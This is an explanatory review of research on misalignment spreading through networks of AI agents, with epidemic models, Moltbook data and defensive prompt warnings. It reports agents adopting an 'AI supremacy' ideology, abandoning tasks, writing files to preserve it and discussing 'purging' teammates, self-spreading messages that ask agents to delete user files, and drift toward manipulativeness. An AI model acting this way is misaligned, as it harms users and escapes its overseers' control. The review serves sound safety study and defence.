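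Cutting links makes it harder for agents to check their answers with each other. If each agent is right 65 per cent of the time and errors are independent, an agent needs 16 contacts for a majority vote to be right 90 per cent of the time. For copies of one model, whose errors are highly correlated, extra contacts would improve accuracy much less while still exposing agents to more false claims.

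Niu and colleagues also ran a live experiment with six Grok 4.3 agents and 36 invented questions. One agent asserted a wrong answer, and its contacts decided whether to adopt it. On average, the first agent convinced one third of its contacts, whether it had two, four or five. This result follows from the design. The prompt told each contact that the first agent's report was 80 per cent reliable and that the contact's own source was between 74 and 90 per cent reliable, and Grok chose the answer with the higher figure in all 420 decisions. Two of the six sources were less reliable than the first agent's report, so one third of the contacts adopted the wrong answer. The experiment shows that Grok can follow this rule, but it doesn't show how readily Grok believes false claims in ordinary work. It also fixed the exposure per link, so it did not test the cancellation.

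In that experiment, agents that had the right answer stayed silent. But when unaffected agents keep talking, extra links can protect a group. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) injected a bias into single Qwen3-8B agents and found that it spread less in densely connected networks, probably because each agent also heard from many unbiased peers. A biased agent at the centre of a network changed about 27 per cent of the other agents' decisions, much more than one at the edge.

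### Ideas that carry instructions to spread them

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent that adopts them to pass them on. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared software project. One had instructions to promote an ideology and could only send messages. Two of the ideologies, about the welfare of whales and of AI systems, were fairly harmless. The others were harmful and promoted either one country's supremacy or AI's supremacy over humans. An automated search had refined the instructions over several rounds, keeping those that spread best.

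The researchers used each agent's private memory file to decide whether it was infected. At the end of the session, they told each agent that it was about to lose its context and gave it one last chance to write down what mattered to it. Another language model scored the files from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1, while one that proposed its own conservation project scored 3. This measure leaves out agents that repeat a message without adopting it, although they can pass it on, just as people without symptoms can pass on a disease.

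Harmful ideologies spread less well than harmless ones. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. AI welfare spread among agents running on all of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents failed to write it in their memory files. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy abandoned their tasks and wrote files to preserve the ideology. Some discussed "purging" teammates that had not adopted it, even when both agents in the conversation had started out uninfected. Seriously harmful actions were rare.

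These results don't show that R was above 1, because the original agent could write to all five others and could have infected them all without any of them infecting anyone. When it could write to only one teammate, which could then write to the rest, few agents adopted the ideology, and it usually didn't spread from that teammate to the others. The search had selected instructions that worked in fully connected teams, so other instructions might have spread the ideology better in this arrangement.

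### What an agent finds in its files

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured p directly in a second setting, a chain of agents that met in pairs. Each agent had ten turns. The researchers then erased the conversation, kept the files and paired the newly infected agents with fresh ones. The text of one file became part of the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that it reads at the start of every session. Agents could edit this file, as they can in OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

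The table covers messages that asked agents to take a specific action, from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. It shows what happened at the next meeting for each place the carrier had stored the message.

| Where the message was | Share of carriers | Next agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | Next agent did not adopt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File in the system prompt | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
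| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About half of meetings led to infection, so these messages would keep spreading if each carrier met more than two new agents. If all carriers had stored the message in files other than their system prompts, each would have had to meet more than six. Preventing agents from editing their own system prompts could therefore cut R, the average number of agents each carrier infects, by about two thirds, if the messages ended up in other files instead. Most epidemic models count an agent as infected wherever it stores the message.

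Models that resisted harmful ideologies could still be susceptible to these messages. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, although neither had adopted AI supremacy in the coding teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even with the message placed in its system prompt, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when the file in its system prompt was almost empty.

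The infection rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because most agents in the chain had nothing else to do. When agents had coding tasks, the messages spread less, mainly because carriers focused on the tasks and forgot to pass the messages on.

### Content that changes on the way

When the messages carried ideologies, agents often retold them in their own words, and some of the content got lost. One message began by claiming that AI agents depend on American technology and ended up being about the Linux computers the agents were running on. These messages spread just as well after they had lost their ideology, so someone counting infected agents would have wrongly concluded that the ideology had taken over. Messages that agents copied word for word kept their content much better.

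Changes can also make a message more infectious. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed four action messages through 20 hops, then tested each surviving version in 50 new meetings. For two of the messages, some altered versions infected more agents than the original. This is natural selection, since only versions that infect an agent reach the next hop. The test was artificial because the researchers erased all other files between meetings. However, Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect in comments justifying a cheat, which became more persuasive along a chain.

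A message with an R below 1 may therefore not stay harmless, because any agent it reaches might change it into a version with an R above 1. From a single carrier, it reaches R/(1 − R) further agents on average, which is four if R is 0.8. At that rate, a thousand introductions that each died out would give the message about 4,000 chances to change in this way.

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a simulated copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could not find a message that infected a second agent through posts alone. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages. Those that did get infected mixed the message with ideas from other posts when they reposted it, and these changes stopped it from spreading.

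The researchers also searched about 700,000 real Moltbook posts from before mid-March 2026. They found roughly 2,000 apparent attempts to start such a spread but no clear success. In one campaign, seven accounts posted at regular intervals and some other agents joined in, but activity died down once the seven stopped. If R had been above 1, the other agents would have kept it going. Checking whether activity continues after the original source stops posting is a useful test because it doesn't require knowing why each agent posted.

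### A warning in the system prompt

One short paragraph in the system prompt stopped the action messages almost completely. It told agents that some ideas try to spread themselves, and told the agents to refuse any request that asked them to do something and pass the request on to the next agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried more than 150 new messages designed to get past the warning, and none spread beyond the first agent. They ran this second test only on Claude Haiku 4.5.

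The warning works so well because it targets the request to pass the message on. Messages soon stop spreading without a clear request, and a clear request is easy to recognize. The peer warnings in Vaid's cheating experiments lacked this advantage because agents can copy a cheat without being asked to. The warning may also make agents refuse legitimate requests that need to be passed on, such as a manager's instruction to use a new log format and inform the other agents.

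The message can die out even if some agents never get the warning. If a share v of agents are immune, R falls to (1 − v) times its original value, so the message dies out if v is greater than 1 − 1/R. With a p of 0.5 and ten meetings per carrier, R is 5, so more than 80 per cent of agents would need to be immune. Slightly fewer might be enough in practice, because warned agents sometimes persuaded carriers to delete the message from their files, whereas immune individuals in a standard epidemic model don't cure others.

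Rewording can make a bias harder for an agent to recognize, and an agent can't refuse a bias it doesn't recognize. In a ring of agents in *Corrupting Ties*, one agent seemed to resist a bias better when the bias came directly from its neighbour than when it had first passed through another agent, possibly because paraphrasing had made it less obvious.

### Antisocial drift in repeated games

Agents can also change each other when no message contains an instruction to change. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents play five rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, talking before each decision. Before and after each game, the agents answered yes-or-no questions that measured twelve traits. In some games all three had the same neutral persona, while in others one was neutral, one benevolent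 and one malicious.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the neutral agent's score for Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others. The last two columns come from games with mixed personas in which the researchers added a reminder before every turn.

| Model | All neutral | Mixed personas | System prompt repeated | System prompt and traits repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
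| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |

The first column can't reflect the influence of a malicious peer, so the contagion is at most the difference between the first two columns. That difference was large for Llama, moderate for DeepSeek and close to zero for the other two. Even so, the agents may not have copied the malicious player, because an agent that has lost points to a liar may become less trusting without becoming more like the liar. The scores come from questionnaires, so they don't show whether the agents would behave differently in other work.

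Repeating the system prompt often made the drift worse, although it was meant to help because models tend to pay less attention to the prompt as a conversation grows. Chang and colleagues argue that the prompt leaves out traits a model has by default, such as agreeableness. The wording probably also contributed, since the prompt called the agent "a competitive game player" and repeating it reminded the agent to compete. Repeating an instruction to be honest might reduce the drift.

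By the criteria of Chang and colleagues, adding the model's own traits to the reminder worked better than repeating the system prompt alone in 33 of 40 cases. Before the game, the researchers identified the traits for which a model agreed with more than 85 per cent of the statements, then included some of these statements in each reminder. However, the statements came from the same question sets that measured the traits, so part of the improvement may come from agents repeating answers they had just read. In three of the four models, agents with these reminders also won more often than agents that only saw the system prompt again.

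### A preference hidden in a number

An agent can even pass a preference to another without either of them mentioning it. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) arranged six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in a chain, with each agent writing to the next. They told the first agent to love a three-digit number and to spread its enthusiasm. For reasons that researchers don't fully understand, the number also made this model more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. The team discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

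Talking about any number can change how an agent answers, so the fairest baseline is an agent's answers after conversations about random numbers. When the animal was a lion, the first agent named it about 20 times as often as in that baseline, the second 6 times as often, and the last twice as often. The effect was still statistically significant in the last agent for three of the ten animals tested.

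The preference weakened as it travelled, whereas in an epidemic a new case can be as infectious as the first. Extra contacts would therefore give more agents a slight preference but not make it stronger. The link between number and animal also differs from model to model, so a team of mixed models should be harder to influence. Every agent in the experiment had to write an instruction for the next one, which made passing something on almost certain.

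Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that made agents more or less truthful. Across a chain of three agents, the two kinds of number changed accuracy on questions about common misconceptions by an average of 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. Talking about numbers at all had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 79 per cent to between 71 and 74 per cent. *Thought Virus* has "viral misalignment" in its title, but the conference version has "subliminal biases", which fits these results better.

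A monitor that reads the messages would notice an unusual enthusiasm for a number but could not tell which preference came with it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* recommends also tracking agents' beliefs, which would have revealed the preference for lions, but only if someone had asked the agents about animals.
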